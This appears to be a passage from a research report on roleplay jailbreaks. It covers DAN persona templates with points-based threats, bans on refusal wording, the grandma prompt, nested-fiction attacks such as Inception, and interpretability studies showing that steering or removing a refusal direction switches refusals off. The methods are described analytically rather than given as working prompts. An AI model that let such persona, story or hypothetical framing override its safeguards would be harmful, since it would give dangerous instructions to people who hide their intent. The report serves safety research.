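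Collu's grading scheme has a separate score for partial results, in which the reply gives the information but adds an ethical disclaimer or discourages the user from acting on it. These replies mix the assistant's usual manner with the character's. A character's biography can't add to the model's knowledge, so a model playing an experienced locksmith has no more information about locks than it had before.

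### Rules about how to answer

Much of a persona template sets rules for the form of the answer, and these rules may matter more than the character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that adding task and answer instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and that then adding a persona raised it by another 12.4. Users in 2023 had no such measurements and wrote their rules by trial and error.

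Some DAN prompts ask ChatGPT to answer twice, once as itself and once as DAN. ChatGPT can then refuse under its own name, as its training encourages, and still comply as DAN. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reproduces a version that labels one reply "classic" and the other "jailbreak". Under that prompt's rules, DAN's instructions must not affect the classic reply. The format also let users see what the persona had changed, which must have helped them compare versions.

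A template known as "Ranti" asks for a single answer containing a moralizing rant about OpenAI's content policies, then a fixed sentence declaring the warning over, and then the reply of an unrestricted model. In Wei and colleagues' interpretation, the model first produces a refusal, and the fixed sentence then makes it natural to continue with a compliant reply.

**Reminders to stay in character** were meant to counter the effect of an earlier refusal. The model uses the preceding conversation to generate each reply, so one refusal influences the replies that follow. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, Willison noticed that when a chat opened with a refused request for crime ideas, it was much harder to get the chatbot to comply afterwards. A reminder puts the persona back at the end of the text, after the refusal.

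The examples people posted make it difficult to tell whether reminders worked. In one, a user asked DAN to choose between a nuclear explosion in a city and the loss of ChatGPT's content policies. ChatGPT refused, so the user told it to stay in character and announced that it was down to 31 points. DAN then chose to save the city. But the user had added the instruction and the point count at the same time, and another try can be enough by itself to get a different answer. Gorrell adds that the answer did not obviously violate OpenAI's policies.

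**Points and penalties.** Those 31 points come from DAN 5.0. DAN starts with 35 points, called tokens in the template, and loses four for every refusal. The ninth refusal would use them up, and DAN would cease to exist. In the version most typical of Shen's Basic community, DAN can also earn five points for each question it answers in character. No program kept the score, which existed only as text in the conversation, so DAN lost points only when someone wrote that it had.

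The points system was meant to penalize refusals, and the Reddit post introducing DAN 5.0 says that it seems to have "a kind of effect of scaring" the model into submission. The idea spread with the template, and Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* passed on the template creator's advice that users could scare the chatbot. Gorrell put the word "afraid" in quotation marks, which seems wise, because a model given a prompt about a machine facing extinction will tend to write what such a machine would say in a story. One would therefore expect frightened-sounding text whether or not the points had any effect on refusals.

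The closest thing to a direct test measured a different outcome, the accuracy of the models' answers. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models hard multiple-choice questions in science and engineering, with and without threats or promises of money. They threatened to punch the model, to report it to HR and, closest to DAN 5.0, to shut it down and replace it unless it answered the question correctly in all 100 trials. Neither the threats nor the promises had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy. The shutdown threat, written as an email, did lower the scores of two Gemini models, but only because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

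In these tests, a prompt that cast the model as an expert with a sick mother, a murdered predecessor and a billion-dollar reward raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost ten percentage points, which fits poorly with the view that threats do nothing. The prompt is much closer to DAN than a bare threat is, because it includes a character, a danger and a reward. It did not help the other models in the same way, and the team treats the result as a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

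Salinas and Morstatter had earlier found that promising ChatGPT a tip made almost no difference to its accuracy. With Llama 2 7B, a small open model, promising one dollar raised accuracy from 41.8% to 52.0%, but promising a thousand dollars resulted in lower accuracy than promising one.

All of these experiments measured correct answers, but a threat could make refusals less likely without changing accuracy. There is some evidence for that possibility in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, where Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that familiar human persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across three newer reasoning models. However, they did not test threats against the model. It is plausible that the points system reduced refusals, but these studies did not test that, and there is even less evidence that it did so through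 fear.

**Bans on refusal wording.** Wei and colleagues tested this rule more directly with a set of instructions that included no persona and forbade apologies, disclaimers and a list of words common in refusals. They reasoned that a model obeying these rules cannot open with its usual refusal, and that once it has begun an answer it will tend to continue. Under the ban, GPT-4 answered eight of the 32 harmful requests, compared with one when it received them without added instructions. Claude v1.3 answered five, compared with none.

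As a check, the team reversed the rules, for example by telling the model to consider apologizing. Neither model then answered any of the requests. This shows that the content of the rules matters, not just the presence of a long list. But the reversed rules encourage refusal, so the comparison with plain requests is a better measure of the ban's effect. Both models answered more requests with the ban than without it, but they still refused most of them.

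DAN's version of the ban is broader, covering any answer that suggests there is something DAN can't do rather than a list of words. The Advanced templates also require the model to make up an answer if it doesn't know one. This forbids the model from admitting ignorance as well as from refusing, and the user may not be able to tell which of the two a made-up answer has replaced.

Even the narrower ban lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on harmless tasks, from 78.6% to 67.1% in Salinas and Morstatter's tests, although few of its replies were unusable.

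### Failures in character

A persona can hold perfectly well and still leave the user with nothing.

A persona template sometimes makes the chatbot refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Shen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a series of campaign emails addressed to different groups of voters, which it wrote when asked without a template. Inside a template from the Exception community, it replied that its only purpose was to satisfy men's desires and that this did not include writing campaign emails. The template had been written for another kind of request, and the model followed it too closely. Such refusals help explain why some of the test categories got fewer answers with templates than without them.

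More often, perhaps, the character invents something. The version of DAN with the classic and jailbreak tags includes a sample answer for the model to copy, in which DAN says that Brazil won the 2022 World Cup, which Argentina won. ChatGPT's knowledge ended before the tournament, so the honest reply would have been that it didn't know, but the sample prompts it to name a winner anyway. DAN 5.0's creator even listed invention among the template's achievements, boasting that DAN could convince people the Earth is purple. This shows the model staying in character, but it isn't evidence that DAN's answers to forbidden questions were reliable.

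Sometimes the chatbot only parodies rebellion and discloses nothing. In one exchange on Know Your Meme, a user asked ChatGPT for something it was not allowed to say. Its ordinary answer was an apology. Answering as DAN, it laughed at the attempt to limit it and declared that the sky was made of jellybeans and that aliens ran the world's governments. The reply has the tone of a jailbreak and would satisfy someone who wanted a funny screenshot, but it would be useless to someone with a real question.

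How a study counts such replies depends on its definition of success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response and did not grade its accuracy, though they note that the answers often looked informative. Yu and colleagues had people sort replies into refusals, uninformative responses, general ones and detailed ones, but their success rate includes everything except the refusals. A reply in which the character talks at length about being free to explain locks, but never explains them, would count as a success. Yu and colleagues therefore also report a score for how detailed the best replies were. When they removed the AIM template's demand for detail, that score fell clearly, while the success rate changed much less.

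## Templates that wrap the request in a story or a hypothetical

A scenario template mainly changes the setting of a request. The user asks for a film scene, a turn in a game or the answer to a what-if question, and hopes it will contain the forbidden material. Many of these templates also include a character, such as the grandmother in the best-known one, but the character doesn't have to be free of rules.

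The lock question that ChatGPT refused in 2023 fits into all of these settings:

| Setting | The lock question in that setting |
|---|---|
| Story or screenplay | A scene in which a burglar opens a front door without the key |
| Game or simulated world | The user's thief reaches a locked door, and the chatbot narrates how she opens it |
| Sentimental role | The user's late grandmother, a locksmith, talks about her work at bedtime |
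| Fiction within fiction | A novelist in a story writes a chapter in which a locksmith gives a lesson |
| Thought experiment | If burglary had never been a crime, how would people open each other's doors? |
| Claimed professional purpose | The user tests locks for an insurer and wants to know how this type fails |

Each setting gives the answer a different apparent purpose, such as entertainment or comfort, but a full answer always describes how to open a lock.

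### Stories and screenplays

A user who wants a method for opening a lock can ask for a burglary scene instead of asking directly. The user then seems to want a piece of writing, and the burglar in the story is the one who intends to break in. Refusing looks less reasonable because crime fiction is ordinary, and a chatbot that would not write any would be over-refusing.

The "imagined scenario" prompts that Yu and colleagues collected include dialogues between film characters planning a crime. With another early template, the user filled in a villain's plan for world domination and asked the chatbot to finish the story in step-by-step detail. A reporter tried this template for the PC Gamer article *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot*. ChatGPT had refused to discuss making illegal drugs, but inside the story it briefly explained how one might begin. The reporter added that a web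 search would have turned up far more.

A small change to the plot was sometimes enough to get past a refusal. Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* describes a user asking Clyde, the messaging platform Discord's chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which the heroes make napalm. Clyde refused, saying it could not promote violence or illegal activity. The user then specified that the heroes would discourage others from doing the same, and this seemed to work. The added condition changed the episode's message without making the heroes' actions any harder to copy.

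Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 consumer products by hand in late 2024 for *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. Storytelling prompts succeeded on 52.1% to 73.9% of tries, depending on the type of harmful request, while DAN prompts succeeded on less than 10%. The team suspects that providers had trained their models against known texts like DAN. Stories have no standard wording to train against, which may partly explain the gap. But Unit 42 used only five prompts per strategy and did not report how often the products answered the same requests without a template.

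A user can also spread the story over several messages, so that no single message contains the whole request. *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records that the security company NeuralTrust used this method in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and got the model to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail.

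### Depicted harm and usable instructions

Putting a request in a story makes it harmless only if the harm depends on somebody meaning the words, as it does with a threat. When a villain threatens to burn down the hero's house, the hero doesn't exist and neither the author nor the chatbot intends to burn anything. Instructions work whether or not anybody means them, so an accurate description of how to open a lock is as useful in a burglar's dialogue as in a manual.

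Philosophers draw a related distinction between using words and mentioning them. A historian who quotes an insult has not insulted anyone, but quoting a working recipe still gives the reader the recipe.

A single reply can contain both kinds of text. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) reported that ChatGPT, answering the lock question as an evil confidant, greeted the user as "my wicked accomplice" and then explained how to use real lockpicking tools. The greeting is wicked only within the role-play, but the explanation could also appear in a hobbyist's handbook.

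People who use these templates often argue that the result is only fiction. For the villain's threat, this is mostly right. A user could send the threat to a former partner, and it would then be a real threat because the user would mean it. But the user would have supplied the intention and the target, and could probably have written the words without help.

Putting instructions in a story does not make them less usable. The burglar and the house are invented, but the lock works like the one on the reader's front door. Such information may be available in any library, which for locks is a good reason to provide it, but that reason applies equally to the same question asked without the story.

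A better reply is that fiction needs realism, since a reader who knows about locks will notice mistakes. But a scene can leave out steps without getting anything wrong. The reader has to believe that the burglar can open the door, but doesn't need enough detail to open it themselves.

Some text falls between the two kinds. Suppose a con artist in a story writes an email that is supposedly from a bank. Like a threat, the email does harm only if somebody sends it to a real person to deceive them. But a well-written one saves a real con artist work, as instructions would, and can be sent unchanged. Computer code is even closer to instructions. Kotaku mentions a request for a film script in which a grandmother reads her grandson the source code of Linux malware, which will run outside the film if it is correct.

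A chatbot writing a story has some freedom to invent details, so the code it writes may not be correct, and a method it invents for opening a lock is only fiction. A provider can hardly rely on this, though, and a user who needed to ask about locks may be unable to tell a real method from an invented one.

The chatbots of 2023 do not seem to have applied this distinction. In Yu and colleagues' tests, role-play prompts avoided a refusal 12% of the time for explicit content, 18% for hate speech, 30% for malware and 35% for misinformation. A model that relaxed only where fiction reduces the harm would be expected to show roughly the reverse. Fiction may have little to do with this pattern, because explicit content also had the lowest rate (once tied with hate speech), and misinformation the highest, in all four of the other template categories. The models probably refused some subjects more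 firmly than others. Unit 42's storytelling prompts also worked best on malware.

### Games and simulated worlds

In a role-playing game, the user says what a character does and the chatbot says what happens next. A refusal would interrupt play, and the rules of the game can seem to replace the provider's. For example, a user playing a thief at a locked door can ask for her next move, and the chatbot is supposed to supply it.

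GZERO's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* reports a case from September 2024 in which a hacker called Amadon got information about making explosives from ChatGPT. Amadon told it that it was playing a game in a fantasy world where its content guidelines no longer applied. OpenAI did not comment. Amadon's claim resembles the one in a DAN template, except that the exemption applies to a world instead of a character. ChatGPT's guidelines still apply to its reply, even if the fantasy world has none.

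A game gives even less reason to include technical detail than a story does. In a tabletop adventure, the thief's player rolls a die and the game master announces that the lock has opened, so nobody at the table has to know how to pick a lock.

The security company Adversa used a different kind of game, in which two cartoon characters took turns adding a single word to a story. Neither character's words were objectionable alone, but read in order, the words explained how to hot-wire a car. By the time PC Gamer's reporter tried this prompt, it no longer worked on ChatGPT, Bard or Bing.

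Giarrusso and colleagues group games with claimed research and experiments, as settings that make a request seem low-risk, and put stories and jokes in a separate group. Games and experiments both suggest that little depends on the answer. But a game is much more like a story in that its characters are openly made up, whereas an experiment is supposed to be real.

### The grandma prompt

The grandma prompt became famous through a screenshot of Clyde that an administrator called Annie shared on the social network Mastodon. The user asked Clyde to act as their late grandmother, a former chemical engineer at a napalm factory who used to describe the production steps at bedtime. The user then said hello and mentioned being very tired. Clyde answered affectionately in the grandmother's voice, calling napalm "a dangerous thing, dearie" and naming specific ingredients.

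OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) dates the incident to April 19, 2023. Gizmodo, which ran the same article as Kotaku, included two posts from that day. One already refers to the "Grandma Exploit" by name, so the prompt was circulating by then and may be slightly older. The OECD entry describes it as prompt injection, but Clyde's own user supplied the text, which makes it a jailbreak in Willison's terms.

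The persona in this template is a grandmother who is neither evil nor exempt from any policy, and most of the template's effect seems to come from the bedtime scene. The scene makes the request look like a bereaved person's wish for comfort, so refusing seems unkind. The grandmother's old job explains why she knows about napalm and would talk about it.

None of this affects the chemistry, and grief is no reason to need accurate details. Someone who missed a grandmother's voice could get the same comfort from a vague account of her day at the factory, or from a story about something else.

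Neither Kotaku nor Gizmodo reported a fix by Discord or OpenAI. According to Metz, OpenAI's general position that month was that it would warn or suspend users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies, and might ban them. Discord, which had called Clyde experimental from the start, switched it off by December 1, 2023, as Engadget's *Discord is already killing Clyde, its experimental OpenAI chatbot* (2023) reported, but there is no evidence that the grandma prompt was the reason.

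By June 2024, the original prompt had become "a bit unstable", according to *Operation Grandma* (2024) by Shimony and Dvash, two researchers at the security company CyberArk. This does not show whether OpenAI had trained its models against that prompt or against jailbreaks in general. Shimony and Dvash wrote a version that used more emotional persuasion, which they report worked on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and several other models, but not on Claude.

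Shimony and Dvash had first tried a grandmother story on the Israeli Ministry of Labor's chatbot. When they asked it plainly how to encrypt files in Python, it replied that the service was available only between 17:00 and 09:00. When they asked for one of their grandmother's bedtime tales about scripts that encrypt files, it wrote the code. This is a weak test of a safety refusal, because encrypting files is ordinary programming and the chatbot, which was meant to answer questions about employment, may have turned the plain request away only because it was off topic. It then wrote a program for recording keystrokes, which is more worrying, although Shimony and Dvash had a low opinion of the code in both cases.

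Another prompt involving a dead grandmother appeared in October 2023. According to Slashdot's *Dead Grandma Locket Request Tricks Bing Chat's AI Into Solving Security Puzzle*, an X user named Denis Shiryaev showed Bing Chat a CAPTCHA, an image of distorted text that websites use to block automated programs. Bing Chat refused to read it. Shiryaev then pasted the same image into a photograph of an open locket and wrote that the necklace was all that remained of his grandmother, who had recently died. This time Bing Chat read the text. Shiryaev had not asked it to play a role. He had made a false claim about his own life, but the same claim could be true for another user.

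### Fiction within fiction

Liam Galvin, who wrote one of the April 19 posts, could not at first get the grandma prompt to work on ChatGPT, but succeeded after adding what he called "enough abstraction". The original prompt has the chatbot play the grandmother, while Galvin's has it write the film script about the malware-reading grandmother, which adds another layer of fiction.

Yu and colleagues describe a similar construction in their hybrid category. The template describes a world without legal restrictions, in which an AI talks to its creator. For the lock question, the chatbot might write about a novelist whose novel includes a locksmith giving a lesson. Each layer adds another person who could be responsible for the lesson. The user still receives the lesson, and the extra layer of fiction doesn't make the method for opening a lock any less effective.

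*DeepInception* (2023) developed a systematic method of nesting scenes inside one another. It compares the effect to hypnosis and to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. The Milgram comparison is only an analogy. The paper's more useful explanation, which is plausible, is that a model is unlikely to answer a harmful request directly, but once it has written the outer scenes, the harmful passage may be a likely continuation of them.

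Nguyen and colleagues tried a template of this kind, a layered science-fiction story, on small models. Nested fiction also worked on larger commercial chatbots. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes a jailbreak called Inception that sets up one imaginary scenario and then a second inside it. Almost the same wording worked on chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CERT/CC rated the problem low in severity on its own but thought a motivated attacker could do a lot with it.

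The notice is less clear about how the companies responded. According to the notice, various vendors made statements and altered their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. It lists DeepSeek both among the affected companies and as "Not Affected". DeepSeek called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture. That description seems fair, but it is not very reassuring, because the same text works on eight companies' products.

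CERT/CC's notice on Inception shows that nested fiction worked in early 2025. CERT/CC did not compare Inception with a single story containing the same request, so the notice does not show how much the second layer contributed.

### Thought experiments

A hypothetical needs no characters or plot. The user asks what would follow if some premise were true, and the chatbot can seem to be reasoning about a possibility instead of helping with a plan. One scenario in Yu and colleagues' collection is a universe where the law does not constrain behaviour.

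A hypothetical changes only the supposed fact and its consequences. If burglary had never been a crime, there might be no trials of burglars and more guard dogs, but a lock of the same design would still open in the same way. The answer to "how would people open it?" is therefore also the answer to "how do people open it?", and the supposition about the law only makes the question sound theoretical.

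A genuine thought experiment usually depends on its supposition. For example, someone might ask how people would protect their homes if anybody could open any lock in a minute. The chatbot can discuss neighbours, dogs and insurance without explaining how to open a lock, because the question already assumes that anybody can.

The second jailbreak in CERT/CC's April 2025 notice also asks the chatbot to describe an answer instead of giving one, in this case by asking how it should not reply to a certain request. A sample of the wrong reply would be fairly harmless if the request were for an insult, since the chatbot would be mentioning the insult rather than using it, but when the request is for instructions, a detailed sample contains them. CERT/CC lists seven companies whose chatbots were affected.

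### Claimed professional purposes

A user who says "I test locks for an insurer" is making a claim about the real world, not asking the chatbot to imagine something. The claim may be true, since locksmiths do ask about locks and security researchers do ask about malware. The people at Unit 42 and CERT/CC could truthfully have said that they were testing a chatbot's safeguards.

A fictional request makes no claim to check, because both parties know that the burglar is invented. The instructions are equally dangerous whether or not the user really wants a story. A true professional claim, by contrast, can change which answer is right, since a lock tester has a legitimate use for an accurate and complete one. But an ordinary chatbot receives only text, and an honest tester and a burglar can type the same sentence. The two frames can also overlap. "Write a burglary scene" only asks for fiction,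 while "I'm a novelist and need this for my book" also claims a profession.

An unverifiable claim can still be evidence, depending on who makes it:

strength of the claim = share of harmless users who make it ÷ share of harmful users who make it

Suppose that 30% of harmless users asking about locks mention a professional reason, and only 3% of burglars do. The claim then multiplies the odds that a user is harmless by ten. If burglars learn that it works and 30% of them start making it too, it no longer changes those odds. If 90% of them make it, it divides the odds by three, because most harmless users don't give a professional reason. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to expect any phrase to become weaker evidence of harmlessness when people share it as a template.

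The chatbot, or whoever trains it, therefore also has to consider what happens if the claim is false. A burglar who falsely claims to be testing locks learns something that is already in hobbyists' books, so it may be reasonable to believe most people who say this. The same trust would be reckless if someone asked how to make a disease more contagious, even if nearly everyone who asked were a real biologist.

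Pure claims of this kind were rare among the early templates. Yu and colleagues' collection has ten "disguised intent" prompts, which claim to be research or a joke. They averaged about 40 words, against 253 for role-play prompts, but their overall success rate was 21%, compared with 24% for role-play. They did slightly better than role-play prompts on misinformation. Ten prompts are too few for a firm comparison, but in these tests a long story was not much better than a sentence or two of explanation. Appeals to somebody else's authority can work too. PC Gamer's *AI chatbots can be manipulated into breaking their own rules* describes how researchers used persuasion techniques to get GPT-4o Mini to break its rules, including telling it that an authority figure had made the request.

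Historical interest, another purpose that is often genuine, makes a request appear to be about understanding how people once did something rather than about doing it. But old methods can still work. The pin tumbler lock on many front doors is a nineteenth-century design, so an accurate account of how a Victorian burglar opened one could still help a burglar today.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes Time Bandit, a jailbreak that relied on confusing ChatGPT about which time period its answers were for. The user either asked about a historical period, as a researcher might, or had ChatGPT pretend to help someone living in it, and then gradually turned the conversation towards forbidden subjects. When CERT/CC tried it, ChatGPT removed the user's message for violating its usage policies and then answered it, several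 times in a row. Some check had evidently recognized the request, but the model did not refuse it. According to CERT/CC, OpenAI has since mitigated the problem.

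## What happens inside the model when a role displaces a refusal

Experiments on open models suggest that the gap between recognition and refusal in the Time Bandit case can also occur within a single model. The model's internal numbers still differ between harmful and harmless requests, but the difference no longer leads to a refusal.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In 2023, before most of this internal evidence existed, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, in which a prompt such as DAN can set a chatbot's other training goals against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its refusals don't cover. For example, a large model may have learned to read Base64, which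 encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, without having learned to refuse requests written in it.

If competing objectives explain why role-play works, a template should work better the more its instructions conflict with refusing, and a persona alone should have little effect. Wei's ban on refusal wording fits this explanation, because it had some effect without a persona. If mismatched generalization is responsible, a template's unfamiliarity to the model should matter most, and the template should stop working once developers train against it. The gap Unit 42 found between DAN and stories would fit this second explanation.

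Most templates fit both explanations, though. DAN, for example, was full of instructions and was unfamiliar in December 2022. A model's answers alone don't show whether it failed to detect that a request was harmful or detected the harm and answered anyway. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal states, which outsiders can do only with models whose weights they can download.

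### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A model processes text as tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that later layers use. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Researchers often look for patterns in hidden states by averaging the states for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for many harmless ones. The result is called a direction because adding it to a hidden state moves that state towards the harmful average, and subtracting it moves the state away.

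Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, got similar results in several types of model. When they removed the direction from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.5% to 50.5%. Removing a random direction raised it only to 8.0%.

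The mechanism behind refusals is more complicated than the term "refusal direction" suggests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines two open models, OLMo and GPT-OSS. Removing one direction is enough to stop refusals in OLMo, but no single direction is enough in GPT-OSS. Even in OLMo, dozens of attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) contribute to that direction, and none produces it alone.

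What the direction represents is also somewhat uncertain. Researchers find it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent the harm in the request or the refusal that follows. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models encode the two separately. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' summary of the result, harmfulness shows up at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it, and some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

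Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) lists several papers, including the one by Arditi's team, that explain jailbreaks as making the model represent a request as less harmful. It also cites work by Zou and colleagues in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

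Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one explanation fits every jailbreak. They take a single successful prompt and search for the fewest internal changes that restore the refusal. In a Llama model, six changes were enough on average. The most important changes in the earlier layers were to the tokens of the user's message, while those in the later layers were almost all to punctuation and the tokens that follow the message. This fits the separation that Zhao's team found. It is also a reason to be careful with averages over many prompts, which can hide several mechanisms.

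### The signal of harm at the request and at the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues have made the most detailed study so far of what role-play templates do inside a model. They wrote four templates that give the model a professional role with a plausible purpose: a threat analyst, a military intelligence colonel, a security tester simulating an attacker, and a historian of security breaches. None is much like DAN.

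They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and output format. For example, a request about opening a stranger's front door might be paired with one about opening your own.

Without a template, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. When the requests were placed inside templates, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%. Qwen3 went from refusing nearly all the AdvBench requests to refusing none.

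In part of this comparison, the plain requests came with a system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant and the templates did not, so the missing system prompt could have caused some of the drop. It probably didn't cause much. Gemma's input format has no place for a system prompt, so neither condition had one, and Gemma's refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. In a separate run that treated the system prompt the same way throughout, the average refusal rate across three of the models fell from 78.0% to 4.4%.

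The 52.7% figure is doubtful because it comes from keyword matching. In the separate run, which a language model graded, Gemma refused 98.8% of plain AdvBench requests. That run used new answers to about half the requests, but this hardly explains such a large gap. Keyword matching probably missed many refusals, in which case the templates had a larger effect on Gemma than the first figures suggest.

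For the internal measurements, the team kept only requests that a model had refused when asked plainly. They looked at the hidden states in two places: the tokens of the request, and the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the last thing the model reads before it writes. In each place they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, once without the template and once inside it. They then calculated how much of the original difference remained:

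score = (plain difference · template difference) ÷ (plain difference · plain difference)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the plain difference was (4, 3) in both places. The bottom of the fraction is then 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25.

| Place | Difference inside the template | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Request | (1.5, 4.5) | (4 × 1.5 + 3 × 4.5) ÷ 25 = 0.78 |
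| Start of the answer | (1, −0.5) | (4 × 1 − 3 × 0.5) ÷ 25 = 0.10 |

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

The real scores were much like these invented ones. When a template removed a refusal on AdvBench, the score in the late layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When these models refused despite the template, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Qwen3 scored 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer, but it never refused inside a template, so there were no refusals to compare. Scores on HarmBench were somewhat higher but followed the same pattern.

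A score can fall because the difference has shrunk or because its direction has changed. Both happened in the example and in the models, but shrinkage was the more consistent sign of a lost refusal. The team could make 20 comparisons between lost and surviving refusals. The difference had shrunk more for the lost refusals in all 20, but its direction had changed more in only 13.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the pattern "safety-relay attenuation", as if a signal about harm weakened before reaching the answer, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified any such relay. Text order also explains part of the pattern. These models read from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can change only later hidden states, not those at the request. Some contrast between the two positions was therefore inevitable. The contrast between lost and surviving refusals is better evidence,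 because the text came in the same order in both groups.

### Editing the signal

A weak signal at the start of the answer might cause compliance or only accompany it. To test this, the team left the prompts alone and edited the hidden states. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal for up to 100% of requests. Removing the corresponding direction from plain requests made the models stop refusing up to 96.8% of them. The team built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the figures show what the edits can do under favorable conditions.

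They also ran a stricter test on requests they had not used to build the edits, although most had appeared in their earlier analyses. They shifted each model's hidden states towards their values without the scenario. With no persona in the template, the rate of harmful answers fell by 72 percentage points in Gemma, 55 in Llama, 37 in Qwen2.5 and 13 in Qwen3. Some of the edits also made models refuse harmless requests. When the template included a persona, the same kind of edit did much less in every model except Gemma. The start of the answer clearly matters, but these edits don't reverse everything a full template does.

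In Llama, the team traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one layer. When they ran a prompt with the scenario but replaced those heads' outputs with the ones from a run without it, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. The reverse swap raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so the three heads alone can't reproduce the full effect.

It isn't clear what these heads respond to. The team suspected that the heads distinguish requests to act out an activity from requests to analyze it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of request changed the answers, but so did swapping them between two differently worded requests for analysis.

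### How the parts of a template combine

Chowdhury and colleagues also split each template into three parts, close to the persona, scenario and response rules used in this report, and tested every combination. Their persona part also states the role's assignment, such as preparing a briefing, and their third part includes the task as well as rules about the answer. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the results were:

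| Parts around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Task and rules | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona, task and rules | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario, task and rules | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The remaining replies neither refused nor gave substantial harmful help.

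The parts of a template raise the rate of harmful answers far more together than separately. Alone, they add 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points, or 21.6 in total, but the full template adds 66.3. A persona makes almost no difference to a plain request, yet raises the rate by 31.2 points when added to a scenario. This may be why testing one part at a time predicts so poorly how a whole template will perform.

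Each part can be added to four combinations of the others. On average, the persona adds 18.5 percentage points, the scenario 26.8, and the task and rules 30.5. That order fits the competing-objectives explanation, under which we would expect direct instructions to matter most. But a persona and a scenario together reach 50.5% without the task and rules, so explicit demands about the answer can't be the whole explanation.

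The persona's low rank is the least certain part of this result. In the four-model version of the experiment, the graders marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. If enough of those and the other ambiguous answers were misclassified in the same direction, the effect of adding a persona to the other two parts could disappear or reverse, but the large effects of combining the scenario with the task and rules would remain. The team also doesn't report having people check a representative sample of the final grades.

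The personas were also all people with jobs, such as a colonel or a historian, and nothing about those jobs implies indifference to rules. Yu and colleagues found that the AIM template, by contrast, relied heavily on its character's amorality. The claim that persona adds least may therefore hold for professional roles but not for villains.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracks which character the model is playing, whereas the experiments described so far track harm and refusal. It uses three larger open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

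With Claude's help, the team drew up 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions in every role, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The team discarded answers that were out of character and averaged the hidden states from the rest, which gave each role its own list of numbers. They did the same for answers the models gave as themselves.

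The team then searched for the direction along which the roles varied most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the model's default character almost at the consultants' end. The team calculated a closely related direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the default character.

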